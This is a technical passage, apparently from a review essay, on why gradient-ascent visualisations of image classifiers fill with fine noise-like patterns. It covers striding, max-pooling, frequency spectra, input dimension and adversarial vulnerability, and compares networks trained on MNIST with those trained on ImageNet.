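A small MNIST network may have no strided layers. With 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border lies in nine windows, so the overlap is even and adds no checkerboard. Many such networks shrink the grid with non-overlapping 2×2 pooling, which also covers positions evenly because each lies in exactly one window. Two pooling steps take a digit from 28×28 to 14×14 and then to 7×7, whereas Inception v3 reduces its grid five times. If the first layer is an ordinary convolution, it also smooths the gradient just before the gradient reaches the pixels.

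These advantages come from the network's design, not the small image. An MNIST network that began with a 3-wide filter and a stride of 2 would have the same 1:2:4 coverage as Inception v3. The fault also occurs in practice with small inputs. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) ran activation maximisation on networks that steer simulated robot arms. These networks take 64×64 colour images (12,288 values) and have only two convolutional layers. The search blurred, rescaled and shifted the image at every step, but fine patterns remained. Dai and colleagues attribute them to the strided convolutions.

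Networks with larger inputs tend to have more reductions, since designers usually want a final grid of only a few positions on each side. But the number of reductions grows slowly, because an image twice as wide requires only one more halving.

### Max-pooling

Max-pooling also adds fine patterns, because the backward pass sends each window's whole gradient to the position with the largest value. Suppose a 2×2 window contains 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The output is 0.9. A slight increase in the 0.9 raises the output by the same amount, and a slight change to any of the others has no effect, so the other three positions receive zero gradient. Average-pooling would give each position a quarter of the gradient.

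| | Gradient at the four positions | Variation within the window |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 0, 1, 0, 0 | three quarters of the squared total |
| Average-pooling | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | none |

Both rows have the same average, so for the same gradient from the layer above, max-pooling passes back exactly what average-pooling would, plus a fine pattern within each window. This pattern is less regular than a checkerboard because the largest value may be at the top left of one window and the bottom right of the next. When windows overlap, as they do in Inception v3, one position can hold the largest value in several windows and receive the sum of their gradients, while its neighbours receive nothing.

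Gradient ascent can also reinforce whichever input max pooling selects. In the simplest case, where the pooling acts directly on pixels, each update raises only the largest value in each window, so the same pixel is selected again at the next step. The picture develops isolated bright points even if the unit would respond just as well to a smooth patch. Layers between the pooling and the pixels blur this effect without necessarily removing it.

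Odena and colleagues noticed both kinds of pattern in pictures made by DeepDream, a program that uses gradient ascent to exaggerate whatever a network detects in a photograph. Some of the texture was a checkerboard, and the rest was less organised. They believed max-pooling caused the less organised texture, but did not test this separately.

A test on a different type of network fits their suspicion. *Bidirectional predictive coding* (2025) trains networks whose layers predict one another's activity, so that the same network can classify images and reconstruct them. Reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images had checkerboards, which disappeared when stride-2 convolutions replaced the max-pooling. The new version also used more computation per training image, and the networks do not use gradient ascent on a class score. Still, max-pooling seems to have contributed more to the checkerboards than striding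 did in this case.

### Measuring the gradient at each layer

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how much fine detail each layer adds. They were studying attribution maps, which show how much each pixel of a photograph mattered to its classification. Maps made from the input gradient had more high-frequency content than maps made by covering or altering parts of the photograph and recording how the output changed, and the excess came from the gradient itself.

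Their main measure is the power/frequency slope. They compute the Fourier spectrum of each map and average the amplitudes over 1,000 images. They then average over all directions at each frequency to get a single curve from coarse patterns to fine ones, and fit a straight line to it. A steep downward slope means the map contains little fine detail. A slope near zero means fine patterns are almost as strong as coarse ones.

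In ResNet50, the slope jumped towards zero at each downsampling step in the backward pass and stayed roughly stable in the layers between those steps. An untrained ResNet50 behaved similarly, so the fine patterns do not depend on anything the network learned. Texture that an untrained copy of a network would also produce cannot show which features the trained one has learned.

The jumps need careful interpretation because the gradient map also changes size at each downsampling step. Muzellec and colleagues warn that slopes from maps of different sizes are not comparable. Comparing two networks at the same layer is a better test. They built a ResNet50 with average-pooling in place of max-pooling, and its gradients had clearly less high-frequency power. But they also replaced the strided convolutions in this version, so the comparison does not separate the effect of max-pooling from that of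 striding. Its gradients still had a small excess at the very highest frequencies, which they thought might come from remaining strides.

The results for VGG16 are cleaner because its convolutions all have a stride of 1 and only max-pooling shrinks the grid. As the gradient passed back through the network, the convolutions in each block made it smoother, and the next max-pooling made it rougher again. The amplitude rose towards the high frequencies after max-pooling, while after average-pooling it was lower there than after an ordinary convolution. Both results match what the arithmetic for a single pooling window would predict.

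In VGG16, max-pooling with a stride of 1, which keeps the largest value in each window without shrinking the grid, added less fine detail than max-pooling with a stride of 2. Increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little further difference. Both taking the maximum and skipping positions therefore seem to contribute to the fine detail.

Herdt and colleagues tried to remove the patterns that striding puts into the gradients of trained networks. They replaced each strided convolution after the first with two stride-1 convolutions and a smooth resizing step between them, and trained these new parts to reproduce the original layer's output. ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 76.15% to 76.05%. The total variation of its gradient maps, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values, fell by 8.2%. A second method left the network unchanged and averaged four slightly shifted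 copies of the gradient at each strided layer, which cut total variation by 13.2%. Across the four networks they tested, the average reduction was 12.6% for the first method and 19.5% for the second.

Two networks can therefore give nearly the same answers on photographs while one has a noisier gradient than the other. But the reductions are modest, and Herdt and colleagues measured them in hidden layers, where a checkerboard does not have to reach the image. When they mapped ResNet34 with DeepLift, a relative of the plain gradient, they saw strong checkerboards in the hidden layers but a smooth map at the input. One possible reason is that ResNet34 begins with a 7-wide filter, which covers the pixels fairly evenly.

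### What the network does with the fine part

If layer design puts so much fine detail into the gradient, that detail might be useless for predicting how the network behaves. Muzellec and colleagues tested this with the linear approximation on which gradient ascent relies. For a small change ε to an image x, the output should be close to

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε·∇f(x),

where ∇f(x) is the input gradient. They removed the gradient's high frequencies with stricter and stricter cut-offs and recorded how much the prediction error grew. Even when they kept only the lowest frequencies, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient. A gradient of zeros, a gradient with its entries shuffled and a gradient of random noise all did much worse. The results for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, and for a vision transformer were similar.

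Filtering also improved the attribution maps. To score a map, they deleted the pixels it ranked highest and measured how fast the class probability fell, then added pixels in the same order to a blank image and measured how fast it rose. For the plain gradient on ResNet50, filtering raised the combined score from 0.18 to 0.28. They concluded that the high-frequency content is uninformative and can be considered noise.

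This need not conflict with the evidence from Yin and colleagues, and from Ilyas and colleagues, that networks can learn to recognise classes from very faint detail, because the prediction test depends on which changes ε one makes. The Fourier transform splits ε·∇f(x) into a sum of separate contributions, one for each frequency, so the fine part of the gradient affects the prediction only to the extent that ε also contains fine patterns.

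Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gradient has a strength of 1 along one smooth wave and 2 along one very fine wave. A change to the image with the proportions of a photograph might have a strength of 1 along the smooth wave and 0.02 along the fine one. The predicted rise in the output is then 1×1 + 2×0.02 = 1.04, and leaving out the fine part of the gradient lowers it by only about 4%, to 1. Gradient ascent changes the image in proportion to the gradient. With a step size of 1, the predicted rise is 1×1 + 2×2 = 5, and the smooth part of the gradient accounts for only a fifth of it.

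The fine part of the gradient can matter little for most changes to a photograph and still dominate a search that follows the gradient. Calling it noise is slightly misleading, because backpropagation computes the gradient correctly and the pixels that receive more of it do affect the activation more. *Feature Visualization* describes the resulting textures as patterns to which the network responds strongly. It says that striding and pooling are an important part of the cause, but that the cause is not fully understood. Features learned from photographs could well be another part.

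### ConvNeXt and vision transformers

ConvNeXt has no max-pooling. Its first layer uses 4×4 windows with a stride of 4, and later layers use 2×2 windows with a stride of 2, so no windows overlap at these steps. This removes uneven coverage but not the kind of pattern in Herdt and colleagues' 2×2 example. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering still raised the plain gradient's attribution score from −0.01 to 0.06.

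Shu offers indirect evidence on the same design. He passed the activity of a network's last convolutional stage back to the pixels and compared the result with the original photograph, using a structural similarity score where 100 means identical. The raw backward signal scored 3.7 for ConvNeXt and 4.8 for ResNet-50, so the absence of max-pooling did not make ConvNeXt's signal look more like an image. When he trained a separate scale and offset for each channel at the boundaries between stages, the scores rose above 40. Because this correction cannot blur a checkerboard within a channel, the gain suggests that badly balanced channels are another reason raw gradients look so unlike photographs, although rebalancing could also make patterns in different channels cancel. The work is a single-author preprint, and it measures similarity to the input rather than spatial frequency.

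A standard vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and applies the same learned filters to each. For patches of that size, this is mathematically a convolution with a stride of 16. Each pixel lines up with only one position in each filter, and nothing in this step makes the gradient match at the borders between patches. Muzellec and colleagues expected transformers to have smoother gradients because they considered them free of max-pooling and striding. Filtering the plain gradient indeed raised its attribution score only from 0.09 to 0.10. But filtering raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, so the advantage of transformers is not consistent.

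Swin, another transformer, processes an image in local windows, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that Swin's gradient maps have a fine texture aligned with those windows. This is a visual observation, with no measurement to support it.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared the spectra of pictures made by activation maximisation with those of the ImageNet training photographs. It averaged over ten pictures for each of the 1000 classes, all optimised for the logits of a vision transformer. These pictures had much more energy at high frequencies than the photographs, even though the search favoured low frequencies. Max-pooling cannot be the cause here, because vision transformers don't use it.

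Training may matter more in transformers than it did in the ResNet50 comparison. *Spec²R* (2026) examined the patch representations of two vision transformers. In DeiT-III, which was trained on labelled images, fine variations that did not follow object outlines accumulated from block to block. In DINO, which was trained without labels, the representations followed those outlines more closely with each block. These are activations, not gradients, but they suggest that a transformer's fine patterns depend partly on how it was trained.

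## What changes when the input grows from 784 to 268,203 values

Striding and pooling can put fine patterns into the gradient at any input size, but a larger input can hold more of them. Each colour channel of an image has as many independent Fourier coefficients as pixels, and these coefficients set the strength and position of the channel's waves. A 28×28 MNIST image therefore has 784 coefficients, while one channel of a 299×299 Inception v3 input has 89,401. A row of 28 pixels can hold at most 14 light-dark cycles, and a row of 299 can hold about 149. The waves that fit on the MNIST grid make up 0.9% of those available in one Inception v3 channel, and the rest are too fine for an MNIST image to show.

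### How much of the gradient is fine detail

The gradient's energy is the sum of its squared entries, and it determines how much one update raises the activation. Summing over pixels gives the same total as summing over the waves that make up the gradient. So if 90% of the energy is in fine patterns, 90% of the rise in activation comes from adding fine patterns to the picture.

In a gradient with a flat spectrum, every wave has the same average strength, so about 99% of the energy lies in detail finer than MNIST can show, meaning waves with more than 14 cycles. In a photograph, the share is roughly half. Amplitude in a photograph falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the number of cycles, so the energy of each wave is proportional to 1/f². The waves with about f cycles form a ring in the two-dimensional grid of frequencies, and their number grows in proportion to f, so the ring's energy is proportional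 to f × 1/f² = 1/f. Adding up the rings from 1 to 149.5 cycles gives ln 149.5 ≈ 5.0, of which those beyond 14 cycles contribute ln(149.5/14) ≈ 2.4.

| How amplitude changes with frequency f | Energy beyond 14 cycles |
|---|---|
| Constant (flat spectrum) | 99% |
| Falls as 1/√f | 91% |
| Falls as 1/f, as in a photograph | 47% |

These figures are calculated, not measured on a network. The last two rows exclude the image's average brightness and the finest diagonal waves, which lie in the corners of the frequency grid. Real input gradients probably fall between the first and last rows. Even the gradient in the middle row, which clearly favours coarse patterns, has nine tenths of its energy in fine detail.

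The three colour channels triple the number of coefficients without changing these percentages.

The finest pattern on either grid alternates from one pixel to the next. On the MNIST grid, each light or dark band is 1/28 of the image's width, not much narrower than a pen stroke. On the larger grid, each band is 1/299 of the width, far smaller than the parts people use to recognise a dog or a pepper. This alternation can look like a rough edge on a digit but like static on the larger image.

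### One unit with many inputs

A larger input also allows more small changes to add up. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, start from the simplest case, a single linear unit with the output

o = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d.

Standard practice is to draw the weights at random before training, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1/d, where d is the number of input values. This keeps the output on the same scale whatever the input size. If the squared input values average 1, the output has a variance of d × 1/d = 1.

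Now shift every input by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each term rises by ε|wᵢ|. For normally distributed weights the average of |wᵢ| is about 0.8/√d, and there are d terms, so

rise in output ≈ ε × d × 0.8/√d = 0.8 ε√d.

With ε = 0.01, the output rises by about 0.22 when d is 784 and by about 4.1 when d is 268,203. A typical output is about 1 in size, so the rise is modest for the small input but larger than the original output for the large one. Shifts of 0.01 with random signs would mostly cancel and change the output by only about 0.01 at either size. The growth depends on choosing the right sign for every input value, which the input gradient provides.

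Goodfellow and colleagues earlier argued that the effect grows in proportion to d, the number of input values. They assumed that the average size of a weight stays fixed as d grows, but in practice weights shrink as 1/√d.

### The theorem for deep networks

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the √d result to networks with many layers, fully connected or convolutional, that use ReLUs. A ReLU is a function that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The proof makes these assumptions:

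- The ReLUs block half of the signals they receive, regardless of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path through the network visits a layer twice.
- Every weight has an average of 0 and a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to its neuron.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and any two weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.

Standard starting weights satisfy the last two conditions by design, and the first is usually a good approximation.

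The gradient entry for a pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit, where each path contributes the product of its weights. When this sum is squared and averaged over the random weights, the products of different paths average to zero, leaving one term per path. Each connection into a neuron with n inputs contributes a factor of 1/n to that term, which is the weight's variance, 2/n, times the ½ chance that the ReLU lets the signal through. A path's term is therefore the probability of following that path in a random walk that goes backwards from the logit and picks one of the n incoming connections at random at each neuron. Every walk ends at some pixel, so the probabilities of all the paths add up to 1, and the expected sum of the squared gradient entries is also 1.

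The length of the logit's gradient therefore does not depend on the network's input size, depth or layout. A shift of ε in every pixel has length ε√d, so its greatest effect on the logit grows as √d, as it does for the single unit. The further result that each entry of the gradient is about 1/√d in size requires all pixels to have equivalent sets of paths to the output. Inception v3 does not meet this condition, because its first layer covers some pixels four times as often as others, but the result for the gradient's total length still holds.

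Average-pooling is an exception to the theorem. Its weights are fixed at 1/a for a window of a positions, which is smaller than a typical random weight, and it shortens the gradient by a factor of √a. The final average over 64 positions in Inception v3 would therefore make the gradient eight times shorter in an untrained network. Training may undo much of this reduction. In a CIFAR-10 test by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, networks with average-pooling resisted attacks better than those with striding or max-pooling, but by less than the theory predicted. After training, their gradients were about ten times as large as at the start.

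### Photographs at several sizes

Trained weights violate the theorem's assumptions, so only an experiment can show whether the growth persists after training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying each pixel, which adds input values without adding information. They trained networks with the same number of weights at every size, spacing out the filter weights so that each filter always covered the same fraction of the picture.

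The sum of the absolute gradient entries grew linearly with √d, where d is the number of input values. √d rises eightfold as image width grows from 32 to 256 pixels. The networks for larger images were also easier to attack with changes of at most 0.08% of the pixel range. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was the same at every size, so the extra sensitivity did not help classification. This is what one would expect if the sensitivity came from inputs that carried no new information.

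The experimenters also tried adversarial training, which means training networks on images altered by an attack. As they strengthened the attack, the dependence on input size weakened and eventually disappeared. Accuracy was barely affected at first, but it had begun to fall by the time the dependence was nearly gone. These networks behaved as if they had first shrunk the enlarged images back to 32×32.

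Enlarged thumbnails are an artificial case, because real photographs contain new detail at higher resolutions. The same researchers therefore built a 12-class set of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256×256 and shrank them. Vulnerability depended on input size in essentially the same way. This time, adversarial training balanced accuracy and resistance better on the full-size photographs than on the small versions, so the networks could use the additional detail.

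### Enlarged digits

Three years earlier, Tanay and Griffin (2016) had reached the opposite conclusion in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They trained a linear support vector machine to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first at the original 28×28 pixels and then with the digits enlarged to 200×200 by interpolation, which multiplied the number of input values by 51. They added a little random noise to every pixel at both sizes.

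| | 28×28 | 200×200 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on unaltered digits | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Length of the change that flips 99% of digits | 4.6 | 31 |
| The same change per pixel (length/√d) | 0.164 | 0.155 |

The change per pixel stayed almost the same. Under the √d rule, it should have fallen by a factor of about 7, to 0.023. Tanay and Griffin explain that the activation grows along with the effect of the attack. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the number of pixels increases, the original output w·x and the change in output w·η (where η is the change to the image) both grow in proportion to d, so their ratio stays the same.

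Dube (2018) makes the same objection in *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*. The value that the attack must reach changes with the dimension, because the lengths of the weights and the images grow with it too.

### Smooth weights and rough weights

The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how neighbouring weights relate to each other and to the image. In the √d argument, the weights are uncorrelated, so their contributions mostly cancel on an ordinary image and the output stays small until an attack removes the cancellation. In Tanay and Griffin's classifier, neighbouring weights are similar, and together the weights look like the average 3 minus the average 7. Their contributions already add up on an ordinary digit, so an attack has less cancellation to remove.

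Consider one pixel with a weight of 0.4, and enlarge the image so that four copies replace it. A classifier could spread the weight over the copies in many ways:

| Weights on the copies | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest rise from shifts of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| 0.5, −0.3, 0.4, −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.014 |

The four copies of each pixel always have the same value in an enlarged image, so only the sum of their weights affects the output. Both versions produce the same output for every training and test image. But the rough version responds three and a half times as strongly to a fine pattern that no enlarged image contains, and a gradient-ascent search would find this pattern at once.

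Both versions are equally accurate on the training images, so which one the training produces depends on the starting weights and other factors. A common factor is weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.04 for the smooth version and 0.54 for the rough one, so weight decay favours the smooth version. A support vector machine has a penalty of this kind built in. The random noise that Tanay and Griffin added to the pixels also favours the smooth version, because rough weights amplify the noise.

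Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), including Tanay, tested this disagreement in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over a small group of training images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used it in their networks. Galloway and colleagues call it a confounding factor that made the analysis of untrained networks carry over to trained ones. When they replaced it with weight decay, the relationship between input size and vulnerability disappeared, and they conclude that the two are not inherently related.

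One plausible reason is that batch normalisation undoes any overall shrinking of the weights, so training can reduce the penalty by scaling the weights down without making them smoother. Inception v3 uses batch normalisation throughout, so it is closer to the networks whose vulnerability did grow with input size. But the √d law describes networks with particular weights and training methods, and does not follow from having 268,203 inputs alone.

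Tanay and Griffin also compared what the changes look like. The change that turns a 3 into a 7 is easy to see, consists mostly of coarse patterns and resembles the difference between the two digits. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet photographs, the change is faint, consists mostly of fine patterns and is impossible to interpret. Resolution alone cannot explain this, because enlarging the digits did not make their changes any less visible. The cause could be the photographs, the deeper network or both.

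They also constructed a task in which following the gradient gives a perfectly realistic result. The images have 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and to give all the pixels on the right nearly equal weight. Following its gradient from a black image turns the right half grey and then white, which produces a genuine member of the other class. This input has 10,000 values, almost 13 times as many as an MNIST digit. A large input is therefore not enough to make gradient ascent fail, although this task is far simpler than recognising any real object.

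### Does the geometry of large spaces explain it?

Some theories attribute the problem to the space of images itself, regardless of the classifier. Dube starts from the fact that almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. If the images a network assigns to a class evenly filled a ball in d dimensions, where d is the number of input values, a fraction 1 − 0.99^d of them would lie within 1% of the radius from the surface. When d is large, nearly every image would then be a small step from another class. Dube extends the argument to regions of any shape and concludes that, for pixels with a bounded range, the average distance to another class shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

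For d = 784, the share within 1% of the surface is already 99.96%, so on this measure an MNIST digit is hardly any safer than a photograph. The predicted distances also look far too small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, digits in a ball-shaped class would lie at most about 0.02 from its surface on average, but Tanay and Griffin needed a change of length 4.6 to change the classification of 99% of their digits. The error probably comes from assuming that images are spread evenly through the region a network assigns to their class.

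*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) measured how unevenly real images are spread among all possible images. The researchers fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most, and calculated its volume as a share of the space of all possible images. For photographs of vegetable seeds, their averages imply a share of about 10^−1,070 at 32×32 pixels and about 10^−35,000 at 96×96. These figures are rough because the calculation needed at least 30,000 images per class, and the researchers had to make most of them by altering a few hundred originals, for example by flipping, rotating or cropping them.

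Such extreme concentration breaks the assumptions behind the geometric theories, including a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues which shows that adversarial examples are inevitable when classes are spread smoothly. In principle, a classifier could therefore resist attacks at high resolution. The concentration also means that the proportion of possible images that resemble photographs shrinks enormously as the input grows. But gradient ascent does not pick images at random, so this proportion alone does not determine where the search ends.

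### From 64 to 400 pixels

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then measured how easily real networks can be fooled at different resolutions. They used three sets of images: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 kinds of food; and ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which of ten AI image generators made a picture. They shrank the originals to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the content stayed the same while the input size d grew from 12,288 to 480,000. For every dataset and size they trained four kinds of network, each once without a defence and once with each of three defences, making 192 networks.

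For each network, they found the smallest distortion that fooled it on 90% of the test images it had classified correctly. The table shows results for the most resistant networks at the smallest and largest sizes. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, as a percentage of the range from black to white, calculated from the published mean squared errors.

| Dataset | Any wrong class, 64×64 | Any wrong class, 400×400 | Chosen class, 64×64 | Chosen class, 400×400 |
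|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.6% | 0.66% | 5.0% | 0.99% |
| Food-30 | 1.8% | 0.75% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| ResynthDB | 0.84% | 0.18% | 1.6% | 0.36% |

The last two columns, which average over target classes, are closer to activation maximisation, which also aims at one particular class. At 64 pixels, forcing a chosen answer required about twice as much distortion as forcing any wrong answer. The absolute gap was smaller at 400 pixels.

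Across all networks and defences on Food-30 and ResynthDB, the required distortion fell in 94 of the 96 steps from one resolution to the next. It rose slightly in the other two, both with the small network MobileNet on ResynthDB.

The √d rule correctly predicts that the distortion per pixel falls, but not by how much for a given network and task. It predicts a factor of 400/64 = 6.25. For the most resistant networks, the measured factor was 3.9 on VegSeed, 2.4 on Food-30 and 4.7 on ResynthDB. For an undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, it was more than 11.

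The study's networks that use CLIP, a vision transformer trained on captioned pictures, complicate the explanation because they resize every image to 224×224 before processing it. The transformer therefore received the same number of values in every test, yet the required distortion still fell as the original images grew. On Food-30 without a defence, the mean squared error fell from 3.99 to 0.61 millionths. When a 64×64 image is stretched to 224×224, an attacker can only add patterns of up to 32 cycles across. A larger original allows finer patterns, and the transformer may be most sensitive to those. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the distortion also fell between 256 and 400 pixels, when the originals were already larger than 224×224. The way the resizing combines pixels may account for some of that fall.

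The results from the convolutional networks have other possible explanations too. The filters have a fixed width in pixels, so each one covers a smaller part of the object at 400×400 than at 64×64. Real photographs also contain more usable detail at the larger size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues accept that their results do not show whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks.

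### From altered photographs to pictures grown from noise

These experiments all alter real images rather than starting from noise, so applying their results to gradient-ascent visualisation is an inference. An attack can stop as soon as the network's classification changes, whereas a visualisation continues through images where the gradient is quite different from the one at the start.

The inference has some support. The theorem for untrained networks does not require the input to be a photograph. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, even without adversarial training, training reduced the gradients on the training images until they no longer depended on input size. On test images, the gradients increased during training and still grew as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network tends to return to its initial gradients away from its training images. Random noise is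 much further from those images than any test photograph, so the gradients on noise may well be large too, though they did not measure this.

The single linear unit gives an idea of the consequences. Its weights have a total length of about 1, so raising its output by 10 requires a change of length 10 along the gradient. Spread over all the inputs, this is a root-mean-square change of 10/√d per value:

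- For d = 784, it is 0.36, about a third of the typical size of an input value.
- For d = 268,203, it is 0.019, or about 2% of that size.

The search has to alter the smaller input visibly to reach the target activation, but with the larger input it could start from static and reach the same activation without a visible change. If the search continues, the pattern will eventually become visible, but by then the activation is already high. The weights in this example are random and independent, so their spectrum is flat and about 99% of the visible pattern would be finer than 14 cycles. A trained network's gradient has more structure, and the smooth digit classifier of Tanay and Griffin would produce a quite different pattern.

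### Visualisations at larger sizes

Few studies directly test how input size affects the pictures. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on explaining image networks, comes closest. It applied activation maximisation to class outputs of Inception v3, first at the normal input size and then with the image enlarged by a factor of 3.5. The larger pictures combined patterns at several scales and seen from several angles. This fits the account of repeated parts, since a larger image has more empty background to fill. But the enlarged runs also used five times as many steps, so either the size or the extra steps could explain the difference, and the comparison is by eye.

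*Refining activation downsampling with SoftPool* (2021) used 512×512 inputs for Inception v3 to get "higher-definition features". It compared two kinds of pooling at that size and found small differences, but did not compare input sizes.

Both cases enlarge the picture for a network already trained on photographs of a fixed size, so the weights do not change. A cleaner test would train one architecture on the same photographs at several resolutions, run the same unconstrained search on each network, and compare the spectra of the resulting images in cycles across the picture. Repeating the test with photographs enlarged from small originals would separate the effect of more input values from that of more real detail.

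## What the comparison with MNIST shows

The early success with gradient ascent on MNIST came from Erhan and colleagues, who visualised hidden units in two networks trained on unlabelled digits, rather than in a digit classifier. One was a deep belief network, which learns how likely different images are and can generate new ones. The other was a stacked denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore a digit after the training program has turned random pixels black or white. Both kinds of training push a network to represent whole digits, so these networks had learned something about p(x), the factor that a classifier lacks. The common claim that gradient ascent works on MNIST and fails on large colour images does not take this difference into account.

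The program also constrained the search by rescaling the image after every gradient step so that its length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) matched that of an average training digit. It stopped when the activation was barely rising, and Erhan and colleagues kept the best of nine runs for each unit. Some third-layer pictures looked like pseudo-digits, but the researchers found that the pictures generally resembled parts of images more than whole examples. When the researchers held a unit on and let the deep belief network generate images, the results looked much more like training digits.

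### High confidence without a digit

Digit classifiers can be very confident about images that contain no digit. Nguyen and colleagues also tested fooling images on LeNet, a small convolutional network with an error rate of 0.94% on MNIST. Their evolutionary algorithm altered the grey values of individual pixels. In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced static for each of the ten digits, which LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. With the pattern-generating network, reaching the same confidence took only a few generations. The resulting images often contained a cue, such as vertical bars for a 1 or a horizontal bar in the lower half for a 2, but were still unrecognisable as digits.

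The pixel-by-pixel search had done much worse on AlexNet than on MNIST digits, even after 20,000 generations. However, the comparison is not a fair test of input size. Random changes explore the 784 values of a digit image much more thoroughly than the 196,608 values of a 256×256 colour image. AlexNet's score was also averaged over ten crops of the image, and each target class competed with 999 other classes instead of 9.

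Retraining helped less on MNIST than on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added fooling images to the training set as an eleventh class, trained a new network, evolved images to fool it, and repeated the process until they had 15 networks. Fooling images made up about a quarter of the last network's training set, yet new ones still fooled it with a median confidence of 99.15%. They suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet because a network can distinguish the generator's patterns from photographs more easily than from digits.

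These MNIST images came from an evolutionary algorithm, so they don't show what gradient ascent would produce. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) started from random noise and used gradient ascent to raise the probability of a chosen digit to at least 90%. An ordinary convolutional network with 99.1% accuracy assigned this probability to unrecognisable images. So did a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to its input. Both networks take only 784 greyscale values, so plain gradient ascent can produce unrecognisable images even when the input is small and has no colour.

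Schott and colleagues also built a classifier that estimates p(x | y), the probability of an image given its class, using a separate image model for each digit. It searches each model for the version of its digit that best matches the image, then scores the match by the remaining difference and by how unusual that version is. Static matches no digit well, so all ten scores are very low. The classifier also adds a small constant to every class, which makes the probabilities for static nearly equal, at about 10% each.

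This classifier was 99.0% accurate on MNIST and did not give high confidence to images far from the training digits. The added constant alone was not enough, because Schott and colleagues also tried it in standard networks and it did not help. All the networks had the same input size, so the result supports the view that the lack of an image model is a cause of fooling images. But gradients can't be computed directly through the classifier's internal search, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give it an unfair advantage against attacks.

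### A linear digit classifier

A linear classifier shows why digits can nevertheless produce recognisable pictures. Suppose it has to tell 3s from 7s, and its output for "3" is

a(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b.

The input gradient is ∂a/∂x = w, the list of weights. It is the same for a perfect 3, a black square and static. Arranged in a 28×28 grid, the weights form an image, and each step of gradient ascent adds a little more of that image:

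x after t steps = x₀ + tηw,

where x₀ is the starting noise and η is the step size. The noise never fades, so the final picture depends on when the search stops and what limits it:

| Limit on the image | Final picture |
|---|---|
| None | starting noise plus an increasingly strong weight image |
| Fixed length | the weight image, rescaled |
| Penalty λ‖x‖² | the weight image divided by 2λ |
| Pixel values from 0 to 1 | white where the weight is positive, black where it is negative |

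The first row suggests caution about the unrecognisable images that Schott and colleagues found. Static with pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1 differs from a uniform mid-grey image by a length of about 8 (0.29 × √784). In Schott and colleagues' tests, a change of length 1.1 was enough to make the ordinary network misclassify half of the test digits. If a change of similar size can turn static into a confident "1", that change would be hard to see against the noise. Erhan and colleagues' search rescales the image and continues for longer, which allows the noise to fade, so part of the difference between the two results may come from the procedure.

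The same penalty gives very different pictures for networks that classify photographs. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes activation maximisation with the objective log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖². For a two-class linear classifier, the result is again proportional to the weight image. For the photograph networks, the pictures are mostly grey, with a few edges and colour patterns, and many look unnatural.

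The last row of the table helps explain a disagreement about what a linear digit classifier learns. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained one on 3s and 7s and looked at the signs of its weights. Changing every pixel by 0.25 according to these signs raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They wrote that the pattern was "not readily recognizable" as having anything to do with 3s and 7s. Tanay and Griffin looked at the weights themselves and recognised the average 3 minus the average 7.

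Taking the sign discards the size of each weight, so a tiny weight looks as important as a large one. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) shows a noisy border about 3–5 pixels wide in the sign image, where the weights are close to but not exactly zero. Training changes each weight in proportion to the value of its pixel. If a pixel is black in every training image, its value is always 0, so its weight depends only on the starting value and any weight decay.

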